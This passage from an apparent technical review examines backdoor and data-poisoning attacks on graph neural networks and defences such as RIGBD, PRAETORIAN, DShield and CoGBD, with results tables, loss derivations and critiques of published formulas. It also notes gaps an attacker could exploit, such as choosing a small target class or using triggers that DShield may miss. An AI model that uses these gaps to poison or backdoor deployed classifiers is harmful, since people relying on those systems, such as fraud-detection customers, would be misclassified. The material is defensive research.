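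MAD cut the ASR of DPGBA to at most 0.68% on all four graphs. The other attacks tested were GTA, UGBA and a clean-label version of UGBA, and the highest ASR of any attack under MAD was 3.76%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. Each measurement used alone also greatly reduced DPGBA's ASR, although with only the distance between representations, the ASR was still about 15% on OGB-arxiv.

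The standard deviation's success is surprising because six more complex outlier detectors failed to stop the attack. In addition, the network that DPGBA's generator is trained to fool takes full feature vectors as input, so it could easily learn to use a difference in spread. The result needs an independent test before a defender relies on it. Clean accuracy on Flickr was also, oddly, the same to two decimal places with and without MAD under both UGBA and DPGBA, although MAD deletes hundreds of nodes there.

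The comparison with other defences is weaker than it looks. Zhao and colleagues give the same figures for RIGBD and DMGNN as Sui and colleagues, and appear to have copied them instead of running the defences on their own poisoned graphs. Sui and colleagues poisoned 3% of the training data, whereas Zhao and colleagues poisoned between 10 and 160 nodes. They also advise tuning the three thresholds for each dataset, but a defender who does not know which nodes are poisoned cannot measure the attack success rate needed to tune them.

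## Detecting poison whose labels are correct

RIGBD and PRAETORIAN's external-influence score both rely on a victim's prediction changing when the trigger disappears. In a clean-label attack, the victims already belong to the target class, so the model may predict their labels just as well without the trigger.

In the two-feature example from the first section, a node's score is the average of $x_1+6x_2$ over the node and its neighbours. Suppose the victim and its three ordinary neighbours average +1.0, which puts the victim in class B, its true class. Adding a trigger node with the values (1, 1) raises the score to $1+6\cdot 0.2=+2.2$. Cutting the trigger's edge returns the score to +1.0, so the victim stays in class B. In the dirty-label version, the same cut moved the victim from class B to class A.

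*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a similar problem with images. Simple label checks miss clean-label poison because its labels are plausible and it lies close to ordinary data, so defenders examine the model's internal representations instead. Research on clean-label attacks against graphs was still scarce in early 2025, according to *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025).

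Correct labels make the attack harder too. The model can already predict a victim's label from its ordinary neighbours, so relying on the trigger does little to reduce the training loss. In *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026) restricted three dirty-label attacks to victims from the target class. With 100 victims on PubMed, the attack success rate was 38.4% for GTA, 64.2% for DPGBA and 71.1% for UGBA. GTA's rate is close to the one-third expected from random guessing. Tripling the number of victims changed each rate by at most half a percentage point.

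### Attacks that leave the labels alone

GCBA and PerCBA change the victims' features without adding nodes or edges, and a model trained on the altered graph associates those changed features with the target class. Yu and colleagues measured ASRs of 81.74% for GCBA and 84.87% for PerCBA on Cora, using an undefended GCN. On OGB-arxiv the ASRs were only 26.84% and 18.06%, but PerCBA's rose to 92.79% when the defender used a GAT instead.

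BA-Logic, the attack that Zhang, Ma and Dai propose, adds trigger nodes and makes the model treat them as more important than the victim's ordinary neighbours. Across the four standard graphs and three architectures, its attack success rate was between 94.88% and 100%, and clean accuracy stayed within 1.4 percentage points of that of a model trained without an attack.

The table gives the ASR on OGB-arxiv under four existing defences. RobustGCN and GNNGuard are GNNs designed to withstand graph tampering in general.

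| Defence | DPGBA, clean-label version | UGBA, clean-label version | BA-Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune | 17.43% | 62.31% | 96.75% |
| RobustGCN | 29.65% | 44.46% | 97.03% |
| GNNGuard | 43.77% | 40.08% | 95.37% |
| RIGBD | 0.01% | 0.19% | 93.23% |

RIGBD almost eliminated the two adapted attacks, so an edge-dropping test can sometimes find poisoned nodes even when their labels are correct. Some nodes in the target class are probably hard to classify, and the model may need the trigger to get them right. But RIGBD had almost no effect on BA-Logic. We can't tell from the attack success rate alone whether it missed the poisoned nodes or found them and failed to remove the backdoor.

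Zhang, Ma and Dai also devised four defences that penalise a model for relying too heavily on particular nodes. BA-Logic's lowest ASR against these was 80.06%. They did not test DShield, the main detector designed with clean-label attacks in mind. There is some evidence that PRAETORIAN works against such attacks, since Yang and colleagues report that their own one-node clean-label attacks reached an ASR of at most 18.1% against it.

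### Comparing a model trained with labels to one trained without

DShield, by Yu and colleagues, looks for two signs of poisoning, one for each kind of attack.

*Semantic drift* is the sign of a dirty-label attack. A model trained on the recorded labels learns to place victims near ordinary members of the target class because they share a label, while a model trained without labels places them far away. A large difference between where the two models place a node therefore suggests that its label is wrong.

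*Attribute over-emphasis* is the sign of a clean-label attack. The victims belong to the target class, so both models may classify them correctly. But the backdoored model relies on the features the attacker changed, so the features that matter most for its predictions are similar across victims and different from those that matter for clean nodes.

The defender trains the backdoored model in the usual way. For the label-free model, the defender makes two altered copies of the graph by dropping edges and setting some features to zero. An encoder, itself a GNN, then learns to give a node similar representations in both copies. If $h_i$ is the representation of node $i$ in one copy and $h'_i$ its representation in the other, the loss for that node is essentially

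$$-\ln\frac{\exp(s(h_i,h'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(s(h_i,h'_k)/\tau)},$$

where $s$ measures similarity and the constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in it. The loss falls when the node's two representations are alike and when they differ from those of other nodes.

This also pushes apart nodes of the same class, which could make clean nodes look scattered. To counter that, DShield adds a second task, in which it hides part of each representation and trains a decoder to rebuild the node's features from the rest, so that the representations keep information about the node's content.

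Poisoned labels can still influence the label-free model indirectly, because DShield uses the backdoored model to decide which edges and features to drop. It removes edges between dissimilar nodes more often and spares features that matter for predictions.

### Two distance matrices and one fused matrix

The defender does not know the target class, so DShield examines the labelled nodes of each class $y$ separately. It calculates the squared distance between every two nodes in the class, once with representations from the backdoored model ($D_{\text{lab}}$) and once with representations from the label-free model ($D_{\text{free}}$). The semantic discrepancy matrix keeps only the increases:

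$$D_s=\max(D_{\text{free}}-D_{\text{lab}},\,0).$$

For attribute over-emphasis, DShield calculates how a small change in each feature would affect the backdoored model's loss on the node. It keeps the features that support the prediction and sets the others to zero. It then compresses the result with UMAP, a method for shortening vectors that is designed to keep similar ones close together. The squared distances between the compressed vectors form the second matrix, $D_a$.

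Anyone reimplementing this step should check the sign in the printed formula. It keeps features with a positive loss gradient, but increasing such a feature raises the loss and so counts against the recorded label.

DShield combines the matrices according to the standard deviation of their entries:

$$D=\frac{\mathrm{std}(D_s)}{\mathrm{std}(D_s)+\mathrm{std}(D_a)}\,D_s+\frac{\mathrm{std}(D_a)}{\mathrm{std}(D_s)+\mathrm{std}(D_a)}\,D_a .$$

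The idea is that a matrix with both very large and very small distances contains more information than one whose entries are all similar. The defender therefore does not need to know which kind of attack is present.

Finally, DShield runs HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves out isolated points, on the fused distances. Yu and colleagues assume that the attacker has poisoned at most half of the nodes in a class, and set the minimum cluster size to just over half of the class. Each class can therefore have at most one cluster, and poisoned nodes cannot form it on their own while they are a minority. DShield treats that cluster as clean and every node outside it as suspect.

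Here is an invented class with four labelled nodes. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 are clean, and node 4 is a dirty-label victim.

| Pair | $D_{\text{lab}}$ | $D_{\text{free}}$ | $D_s$ | $D_a$ | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 | 18 | 16 | 1 | 14.4 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 2 | 10.9 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 8.1 |

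In the backdoored model, node 4 is as close to the other three nodes as they are to one another, but without labels it is far from all of them. The standard deviation over the full four-by-four matrix, including the zeros on the diagonal, is about 5.79 for $D_s$ and 0.71 for $D_a$, so the semantic matrix $D_s$ gets 89% of the weight. The minimum cluster size is three. Nodes 1 to 3 are at most 2.9 apart and form the cluster, while node 4 is at least 8.1 from each of them and becomes a suspect. If node 4 were a clean-label victim, the large distances would be in $D_a$ instead, and that matrix would get most of the weight.

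The weights also depend on scale, which is a weakness. Multiplying every entry of $D_a$ by ten would multiply its standard deviation by ten and raise its weight in the example from 11% to 55% without adding any information. The method does not put the two matrices on a common scale before combining them, even though they come from different kinds of vectors.

### Working out the target class

Clustering can flag suspects in every class, since every class has some unusual members. Removing all the suspects would lower clean accuracy, so DShield tries to identify the target class and returns the suspects in other classes to the training data.

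To do this, the defender trains another classifier that performs well on the presumed clean nodes and badly on the suspects. For each class $y$, DShield averages the representations of the presumed clean nodes to find their centre. The suspicion score $s_y$ is the average squared distance of the suspects in that class from the centre. Real victims should be further from it than clean nodes that merely look unusual. DShield then selects any class for which

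$$\frac{|s_y-\mathrm{median}(s)|}{\mathrm{MAD}(s)}>\beta,$$

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the scores from their own median. (The published formula has ≤ where this one has >, but that would select the ordinary classes, and the discussion of $\beta$ only makes sense the other way round.)

Suppose seven classes have the scores 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 9.0, 2.4, 2.1 and 1.8. The median is 2.1 and the MAD is 0.2. The class with a score of 9.0 has a ratio of 34.5, and no other class has a ratio above 1.5. The example commands published with DShield use $\beta=2.5$, and with this value the rule selects only that class. The rule can also select several classes if the attacker has several targets.

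A defender can therefore use DShield without knowing the target class in advance, but the rule needs enough classes for comparison. With three classes, it can easily select one when there has been no attack. For example, scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.4 have a MAD of 0.1, which gives the highest score a ratio of 3. If three scores were spread uniformly at random, at least one class would have a ratio above 2.5 in about 57% of cases. A false selection would harm only the suspects in the selected class.

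The rule cannot work with two classes, because the median lies halfway between the two scores and both have a ratio of exactly 1. Yu and colleagues nevertheless report good results for an adapted DShield on PROTEINS, a two-class set of whole graphs, so their code may handle this case differently. The problem would affect a fraud detector with the classes "honest" and "fraud". It would also affect the setting in *BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), where a model learns two classes at a time and the attacker poisons the first pair. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested five defences there, but not DShield. A defender who screened that first pair with the published rule would need to get the target label from somewhere else.

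### Results against both kinds of attack

Yu and colleagues tested DShield against 21 attacks on seven datasets. Twelve of the attacks target node classification, four target whole-graph classification, and five are combinations or adaptive attacks. The researchers compared DShield with six other defences: Prune, the related defence Isolate, two versions of XGBD, anti-backdoor learning, and random smoothing, which trains on randomly thinned copies of the graph.

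The best-known result is for UGBA, a dirty-label attack, on Cora, where DShield cut the ASR from 97.51% to 1.33%. The next best defence, Prune, left it at 54.47%. Clean accuracy was 82.15% with DShield and 83.03% without a defence. DShield's lead over the other defences is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison left out OD and RIGBD, and Zhang and Dai had already reported that OD cut UGBA's ASR to zero on the same graph.

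The clean-label results are more distinctive. The table gives the ASR with a GCN as the final model.

| Graph | Attack | No defence | Best rival | DShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCBA | 81.74% | 4.61% | 1.11% |
| Cora | PerCBA | 84.87% | 27.68% | 3.41% |
| PubMed | GCBA | 78.86% | 74.05% | 1.91% |
| PubMed | PerCBA | 100.00% | 72.90% | 8.09% |
| Flickr | GCBA | 60.48% | 0.02% | 1.66% |
| Flickr | PerCBA | 7.05% | 0.16% | 0.04% |
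| OGB-arxiv | GCBA | 26.84% | 2.73% | 0.00% |
| OGB-arxiv | PerCBA | 18.06% | 0.34% | 0.00% |

The best rival defence changes from row to row, and a defender could not have known which one to choose. Random smoothing had the lowest ASR for GCBA on Flickr, but it lowered clean accuracy from 50.84% to 40.48%. Prune raised GCBA's ASR on Cora to 99.70%. As with SPEAR, cutting edges to ordinary neighbours gives a victim's altered features more weight.

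DShield's clean accuracy in these tests was at most 3.6 percentage points below the undefended model's. Several of the attacks are weak on the two larger graphs, so the tests with a GAT are a useful addition. In those tests, PerCBA's ASR was over 85% on all four graphs without a defence, and DShield cut it to at most 0.62%.

DShield did less well in a few dirty-label tests. On OGB-arxiv, GB-FGSM, which uses a single optimised trigger node, still had an ASR of 35.72%. SBA had a similar ASR of 35.91% on PubMed, but little of its backdoor may have survived, because in most related tests on that graph, models trained without any poison put 38% to 40% of the nodes with triggers in the target class.

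DShield took about 64 seconds on Cora, three minutes on PubMed, 18 minutes on Flickr and 20 minutes on OGB-arxiv. Running UMAP and HDBSCAN with a faster software library cut the time to about 20 seconds on Cora and three minutes on OGB-arxiv. Prune took less than four seconds on every graph. DShield's distance matrices could become a problem on larger datasets, because their size grows with the square of the number of labelled nodes in a class. With 100,000 such nodes, each matrix would have 10 billion entries.

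### Dependence on the label-free model

Ablations confirm that the two matrices serve different purposes. The table shows the ASR when Yu and colleagues ran DShield with one component removed. "Random dropping" means that they dropped edges and features at random, instead of by importance, when training the label-free model.

| Graph | Attack | No reconstruction task | Random dropping | No UMAP |
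|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | UGBA | 63.84% | 63.84% | 0.12% |
| Cora | GCBA | 0.25% | 2.09% | 74.54% |
| PubMed | UGBA | 63.04% | 61.24% | 0.20% |
| PubMed | GCBA | 1.07% | 0.95% | 15.91% |
| Flickr | UGBA | 7.31% | 6.84% | 3.00% |
| Flickr | GCBA | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| OGB-arxiv | UGBA | 74.05% | 96.21% | 0.00% |
| OGB-arxiv | GCBA | 0.20% | 1.09% | 4.87% |

Changes to the label-free model let UGBA through but hardly affect GCBA, while removing UMAP does the reverse. (The two identical figures for UGBA on Cora also have identical standard deviations and clean accuracies, so one of them is probably a copying error.)

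The UGBA results show that semantic drift can be unreliable. On OGB-arxiv, changing only how the training procedure drops edges and features raised the ASR from zero to 96.21%. A defender therefore needs a label-free model that separates the classes well, but has no trusted labels to check whether it does. On a graph where features and edges are only weakly related to class, clean nodes with the same label may be as far apart in the label-free model as victims are.

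DShield's settings are also difficult to choose. On Cora, its accuracy in identifying UGBA's victims rose and then fell as $\beta$ increased, but a defender cannot measure that accuracy without already knowing the victims. The published example commands train the classifier for 200 rounds against UGBA and 400 against a mixture of attacks, but a real defender could not tell which of the two they faced.

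### When victims outnumber clean nodes

The assumption that at most half of a class is poisoned can fail in standard benchmarks. If a tenth of Cora's training nodes have labels, each class has about 31 labelled nodes on average. Ten dirty-label victims would make up about a quarter of the enlarged target class. With 40 victims, the number that Zhang, Lin and colleagues use to test RIGBD, poisoned nodes would be the majority. The same happens on OGB-arxiv, where an average class has about 340 labelled nodes and there are 565 victims. The large cluster could then consist of victims, in which case DShield would keep them and treat the clean nodes as suspects.

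Yu and colleagues used 160 victims on OGB-arxiv and between 5 and 30 on Cora, and found that DShield's performance was stable over that range. If Cora had the 541 labelled nodes listed in their table of datasets, or about 77 per class, 30 victims of a clean-label attack would be a minority of the labelled nodes in an average class. If fewer nodes were labelled, 30 could be nearly all of them. Classes also vary in size, and an attacker who can choose the target class would benefit from choosing a small one.

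### Clean-label triggers that DShield may miss

The clean-label attacks in DShield's evaluation use large triggers. When Yu and colleagues varied the trigger size on Cora, they changed between 100 and 350 of a node's roughly 1,400 features. SPEAR, a dirty-label attack, changes about 2% of the features, or fewer than 30. A clean-label attack that changed so few features might be too weak to succeed, but if it did succeed, the altered features would make up a much smaller part of the vectors that DShield compares.

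BA-Logic puts its trigger in neighbouring nodes and leaves the labelled node's own features unchanged, so the attribute matrix, which covers only those features, does not capture the trigger. The semantic matrix is designed to reveal wrong labels, whereas BA-Logic's victims have correct ones. DShield might still detect them, since the label-free encoder also averages over neighbours and the trigger nodes could move a victim's embedding away from the rest of its class. But BA-Logic requires its trigger nodes to resemble the victim, which should weaken this effect.

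## Training a classifier that ignores the trigger

A detector outputs a list of suspected victims and sometimes of suspected trigger nodes. Deleting them and training an ordinary classifier on the rest of the graph often leaves much of the attack in place. Several defences therefore keep the suspected nodes and use them as examples of what the model should not learn.

### Why deleting the suspects is not enough

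Zhang and colleagues tested deletion under ideal conditions by removing every DPGBA trigger from the training data. They then trained a two-layer GCN and attached triggers to the test nodes. The model still put 34.72% of these nodes in the target class on Cora and 5.4% on OGB-arxiv. Random guessing would give 14.29% and 2.5% if the classes were equally common.

The model reacts to DPGBA's trigger even without having been trained on it, because the trigger nodes resemble the usual neighbours of target-class nodes. In the first section's example, a node with the value −1 has neighbours at −1.2, −1.0 and −0.8, and positive averages indicate class B. Suppose an attacker targeting class B links this node to three new nodes with the value +1.5, which is normal for that class. The average over all seven nodes is about +0.07, so a model trained on clean data assigns the node to class B. Deleting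 poisoned nodes from the training graph can't prevent this, so the model has to learn some difference between the trigger and genuine class-B neighbours.

Deletion did even worse in Yang and colleagues' experiments. When they deleted the nodes PRAETORIAN flagged and retrained normally, the average attack success rate was 66.07%, compared with about 85% without a defence.

Missed victims probably explain much of this on OGB-arxiv. In the main experiments, PRAETORIAN missed about 51 of UGBA's 565 victims and 76 of DPGBA's. Dai and colleagues reached an ASR above 96% on this graph with only 160 victims, so several dozen could keep a backdoor partly effective.

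On Cora, PRAETORIAN found all the victims of SBA, UGBA and DPGBA and 86% of GTA's, but the average ASR after deletion was still 62.4%. Even if deletion had no effect on SBA and GTA, UGBA and DPGBA would have to average about 51% to reach that figure. Their triggers must therefore work fairly well on models trained on almost no poison.

Yu and colleagues give the same reason for adding a penalty to DShield's training loss: attackers optimise some triggers so well against a stand-in model that the triggers also work on other models. In their tests with mixtures of two attacks, models trained without any poison had an ASR of about 8% on Cora but 38% to 40% on PubMed.

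Deletion sometimes works. In one test, CoGBD stopped UGBA after finding its trigger nodes but none of its victims. The unlearning part of CoGBD's loss had no real victims to act on, so cutting the trigger nodes' edges must have stopped the attack. The victims kept their wrong labels, but the model could no longer connect those labels with the trigger. A defender can't count on this, because it works only when the defender finds nearly all the trigger nodes and the triggers have little effect on a clean model.

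### Reversing what the model has learned

The alternative to deleting suspected nodes is unlearning, which trains the model to be less confident that those nodes belong to the target class. The idea comes from Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), a 2021 method for image classifiers by Yige Li, Xixiang Lyu and colleagues.

Early in training, ABL isolates the examples the model has learned fastest, so the defender needs no separate detector. It then reverses the gradient on those examples to raise their loss, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target class.

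Three groups of researchers have tested ABL on Cora. The table gives the ASR without a defence and with ABL.

| Study | Victims | GTA | UGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 40 | 98.98% → 19.93% | 98.76% → 15.13% |
| *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* | 40 | 99.78% → 31.37% | 99.63% → 55.13% |
| Yu and colleagues | 10 | 96.22% → 97.79% | 97.51% → 97.42% |

The number of victims may explain part of the disagreement, since a model is less likely to learn a trigger early if it appears on only ten nodes. The first two studies both found that ABL hardly helps against DPGBA on Cora. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* also found that ABL had almost no effect on SPEAR on Cora, lowering the ASR from 97.27% to 97.12%.

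If the model learns poisoned and clean nodes at similar speeds, ABL will isolate many clean nodes and unlearn their correct labels. Some of the accuracy figures fit this explanation. In Zhang and colleagues' tests against DPGBA on PubMed, ABL lowered clean accuracy from 85.22% to 79.45% and still left an ASR of 48.58%. The graph defences also reverse the gradient on suspected nodes, but they use their own detectors to choose those nodes.

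### Four versions of the loss

Let $L$ be the set of labelled nodes, $S$ the suspected victims and $T$ the suspected trigger nodes. Let $p_i$ be the probability the model assigns to the target class for node $i$, and $\ell_i$ the cross-entropy loss for the node's recorded label. For a suspected victim, the recorded label is the target class, so $\ell_i=-\ln p_i$.

RIGBD trains its final classifier by minimising

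$$\sum_{i\in L\setminus S}\ell_i+\sum_{i\in S}\ln p_i .$$

The first sum is the ordinary training loss on the remaining labelled nodes. The second sum falls as the model becomes less confident that the suspected nodes belong to the target class. The suspected nodes stay in the graph with their triggers attached, so the model makes these predictions with the trigger present.

PRAETORIAN uses the same logarithm but includes the trigger nodes:

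$$\sum_{i\in L\setminus S}\ell_i+\sum_{i\in S\cup T}\ln p_i .$$

The defender calculates the first sum on a copy of the graph without any of the suspects, so that the trigger cannot distort training on clean nodes, and the second on the original graph, where the triggers are still in place. Trigger nodes normally have no labels, so the defender gives them the label of the victims they were found with. If PRAETORIAN finds several target classes, the classifier unlearns, for each group of suspects, that group's target class.

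CoGBD gives every node a weight and controls the strength of unlearning with a constant $\lambda$:

$$\sum_{i\in L}w_i^L\,\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i\in S}w_i^S\,\ln p_i .$$

*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* defines $L$ as all labelled training nodes but discusses it as if it excluded the suspects. With equal weights and $\lambda=0.1$, the value that usually worked best, a suspect in both sums would contribute $\ell_i-0.1\,\ell_i=0.9\,\ell_i$, so the model would still learn its poisoned label at 90% of the normal weight. A reimplementation should therefore leave the suspects out of the first sum.

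CoGBD also cuts the edges of suspected trigger nodes before this training begins. If this removes a victim's whole trigger, the model unlearns the victim's wrong label with the trigger absent, so it learns little about resisting the trigger later. Feature triggers and any trigger nodes the detector missed stay on the victim.

DShield averages the losses and applies a second logarithm to the unlearning part:

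$$\frac{1}{|L\setminus S|}\sum_{i\in L\setminus S}\ell_i-\gamma\,\ln\Big(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}-\ln p_i\Big).$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. The defender calculates the penalty on a graph that keeps only edges touching a suspect, and calculates the first term on the whole graph.

### A push that grows as it succeeds

Like the general objective in the first section, the unlearning term in RIGBD, PRAETORIAN and CoGBD has no lower limit, and its gradient shows why this matters in training. A classifier gives each class $c$ a score $z_c$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. For the target class $t$,

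$$p_t=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}},\qquad \ln p_t=z_t-\ln\sum_c e^{z_c}.$$

Differentiating with respect to the target's logit and any other logit gives

$$\frac{\partial \ln p_t}{\partial z_t}=1-p_t,\qquad \frac{\partial \ln p_t}{\partial z_c}=-p_c\quad(c\neq t).$$

Training moves the logits against the gradient, so it lowers the target's logit in proportion to $1-p_t$ and raises each of the others in proportion to its own probability. Suppose the model gives a suspect probabilities of 0.8 for the target class, 0.15 for class A and 0.05 for class C. The target's logit then falls in proportion to 0.2, and the logits of A and C rise in proportion to 0.15 and 0.05. The second-ranked class gains most, and for a dirty-label victim it will often be the true class, although the loss doesn't guarantee this.

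The downward push, $1-p_t$, grows as the model's probability for the target class falls. It is 0.5 when that probability is 50%, 0.9 when it is 10% and 0.99 when it is 1%. Ordinary training pushes upward by the same amount, but there $1-p_t$ shrinks towards zero as the model learns the label. In unlearning it approaches 1, so the push stays strong long after the model has stopped predicting the target class.

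In practice, unlearning does not stop on its own. The losses on clean nodes penalize changes that would harm performance on those nodes, and the defender ends training after a fixed number of rounds. Yang and colleagues train for 400 rounds and keep the final model. The number of rounds therefore affects both how far the model unlearns and how well it fits the clean nodes.

A term that does fade is $-\ln(1-p_t)$, which DMGNN uses for its explanations. Its gradient with respect to the target's logit is simply $p_t$. DShield's second logarithm has an intermediate effect. With one suspect, the push is

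$$\gamma\,\frac{1-p_t}{-\ln p_t}.$$

The table compares the three, with $\gamma=1$ for DShield.

| Probability of target class | Push from $\ln p_t$ | Push from $-\ln(1-p_t)$ | Push in DShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.0001% | 1.00 | 0.000001 | 0.07 |

DShield pushes the model away from the target class most strongly when the model gives that class a high probability, and more weakly as that probability falls. The plain logarithm barely changes a model that already gives the target class a probability of 99%, which would be a problem for a defender repairing a finished backdoored model. This weakness matters less when training starts from scratch, since a new model for seven classes typically gives each a probability near 14%.

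Yu and colleagues, who introduce a similar loss for finding the target class, explain that the second logarithm is meant to stop training from reducing the difference between the clean loss and the suspects' loss by letting both grow. Suppose the clean loss rises from 0.2 to 5 while the suspects' loss rises from 2 to 20. The plain difference improves from −1.8 to −15, although the model has become useless on clean nodes. With the logarithm, the total worsens from about −0.5 to +2.0. The penalty still has no lower limit, but lowering it further soon requires far smaller probabilities. Starting from 1%, the probability would have to fall to about four in a million to lower the penalty by one more unit, whereas with the plain logarithm it would only have to fall to 0.37%.

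Too much unlearning could also create a new weakness, where the trigger pushes nodes away from the target class. In the two-feature example, a node's score is the average of $x_1+w\,x_2$, and the backdoor comes from $w=6$. If unlearning pushed $w$ to −6, a trigger node that raised the average of $x_2$ to 0.2 would lower the score by 1.2. A genuine class-B node whose $x_1$ averages 1.0 would then score −0.2 and be classified as A. An attacker could use this against a fraud detector by attaching triggers to honest customers to get them classified as fraudsters. Neither ASR nor clean accuracy would reveal the problem, because ASR counts only predictions of the target class and clean accuracy covers only nodes without triggers.

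### What the trigger nodes add

Yang and colleagues compared three ways of using the same list of suspected poisoned nodes. The table gives the ASR for each, averaged over the attacks they tested.

| Treatment of suspects | Cora | PubMed | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion only | 62.4% | 70.4% | 65.5% |
| Deletion, then unlearning on victims | 4.7% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Deletion, then unlearning on victims and trigger nodes | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

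Almost all of the improvement comes from the victims. Adding trigger nodes reduces the ASR by another 3.9 percentage points on Cora and 2.0 on PubMed, and makes no difference on OGB-arxiv. One likely reason is that Cora has only ten victims, so adding three trigger nodes for each increases the number of examples from 10 to 40. OGB-arxiv has hundreds of victims, so the trigger already appears in many different surroundings.

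Unlearning on victims also improved clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points compared with deletion alone, possibly because it counteracts the wrong labels of victims that the detector missed. A defender who has only RIGBD's list of victims loses relatively little by not identifying the trigger nodes, provided the list is good.

### CoGBD's weights and a doubtful minus sign

CoGBD flags a fixed 3% of the nodes, which produces many false alarms. On OGB-arxiv it flags about 4,100 nodes, but the attack involves only 2,260 (565 victims, each with three trigger nodes). Even a perfect ranking would therefore include over 1,800 clean nodes. Some of these are labelled, and unlearning their correct labels would harm the model. The weights are meant to limit this damage.

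The weights depend on a suspicion score $s_i$:

$$s_i=\sigma\Big(-\frac{e_i-\mu_e}{\tau\,\sigma_e}\Big),\qquad w_i^L=(1-s_i)^a,\qquad w_i^S=s_i^{\,b}.$$

Here $e_i$ is the node's reconstruction error, $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors, and $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constants $\tau$, $a$ and $b$ control how sharply the weights change.

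The minus sign contradicts the explanation after the formula, in which a larger $s_i$ means a stronger deviation from normal patterns. For a node whose error is two standard deviations above the mean, with $\tau=0.5$ and $a=b=1$, the printed formula gives a suspicion score of $\sigma(-4)\approx 0.02$. If the node is a suspect, it has almost no weight in unlearning. If it is a victim that the detector missed, its wrong label keeps 98% of its weight in ordinary training. Without the minus sign, the score is 0.98 and both weights match the explanation.

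This may be a misprint, but the paper is also inconsistent elsewhere. Its introduction describes the weights on suspected victims as inversely related to their errors, which matches the printed formula. Its discussion of $\tau$ associates larger values with sharper penalties, but dividing by a larger number makes the scores more alike. A defender reimplementing the method should remove the minus sign and check that nodes with large errors receive high suspicion scores.

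*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* also tests CoGBD without the weights on OGB-arxiv. The table gives ASR and clean accuracy.

| Attack | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| GTA | 0.17% / 60.51% | 0.00% / 65.08% |
| UGBA | 2.23% / 63.64% | 2.88% / 65.42% |
| DPGBA | 4.38% / 63.37% | 0.06% / 65.98% |
| SPEAR | 0.28% / 63.92% | 0.00% / 67.23% |

The weights mainly protect clean accuracy, which is 1.8 to 4.6 points higher with them, while the ASR is low with or without them. The experiment doesn't show which sign the code uses, because the printed formula could also improve accuracy. It would almost switch off unlearning for the nodes with the largest errors, including the false alarms.

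### When a few victims are enough

Unlearning can stop an attack even when the detector misses most of the victims. In the earlier example with two rounds of edge dropping at $\beta=0.1$, RIGBD found only 17.4% of DPGBA's victims on OGB-arxiv, or about 98 of 565. Its unlearning loss still cut the ASR to 1.86%. When Zhang and colleagues deleted the same nodes and trained normally, the ASR was about 80%.

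They explain this by the similarity between triggers. If the missed triggers resemble the detected ones, learning to resist the detected ones should also help against the others. They also argue that RIGBD finds the triggers with the strongest effect, so the ones it misses influence training less.

Similarity can't be the whole explanation. If the model gave every victim the same probability $p$ of being in the target class, the 98 suspects would contribute $98\ln p$ to the loss and the 467 missed victims $-467\ln p$. The total, $-369\ln p$, is lowest when $p = 1$, so the backdoor would survive. The second argument also fits this experiment poorly, since RIGBD probably missed most of the other victims because it never dropped their trigger edges, not because their triggers were weak.

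The uneven gradients may be the missing part of the explanation. A missed victim stops influencing training once the model has learned its label, which the model can do partly by memorising the victim's own features and ordinary neighbours. Suspects, however, keep pushing the model away from the target class. Training could therefore keep the missed victims in the target class while teaching the model to treat the trigger as evidence against that class. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with $-\ln(1-p)$ in place of $\ln p$, which would make the suspects' influence fade too.

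PRAETORIAN's results show that low recall isn't always enough. The table includes two tests on PubMed that used only the method's internal-correlation score, the earlier test that flagged the top 1% of nodes (averaged over attacks), and one with a clean-label version of DPGBA on Cora.

| Test | Victim recall | Victim precision | ASR after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, PubMed | 15.50% | 100.00% | 1.73% |
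| UGBA, PubMed | 19.00% | 60.00% | 54.40% |
| Top 1% flagged, PubMed | 97.25% | 19.43% | 65.84% |
| Clean-label DPGBA, Cora | 28.00% | 50.83% | 18.09% |

Correctly identifying about six of the 40 victims was enough to stop GTA, but UGBA still had an ASR above 50% at a similar recall. The detector's precision against UGBA was 60% over five runs, which suggests that it found nothing in two of them. Even if the ASR was 100% in those two runs, it would have averaged at least 24% in the other three.

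The test that flagged the top 1% found nearly every victim but still left an ASR of 65.84%. PRAETORIAN groups suspects by their recorded labels, so false suspects from several classes make the model unlearn correct labels in all of those classes. A short list containing only victims can therefore be more useful than a long one that includes nearly all of them along with false suspects.

Unlearning also depends on the threshold for starting it. PRAETORIAN skips unlearning unless at least five suspects share a label. On Cora, where each attack had ten victims, the average ASR was 0.40% with a minimum of five suspects, 22.43% with ten and 46.19% with eleven.

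### Triggers that do not resemble one another

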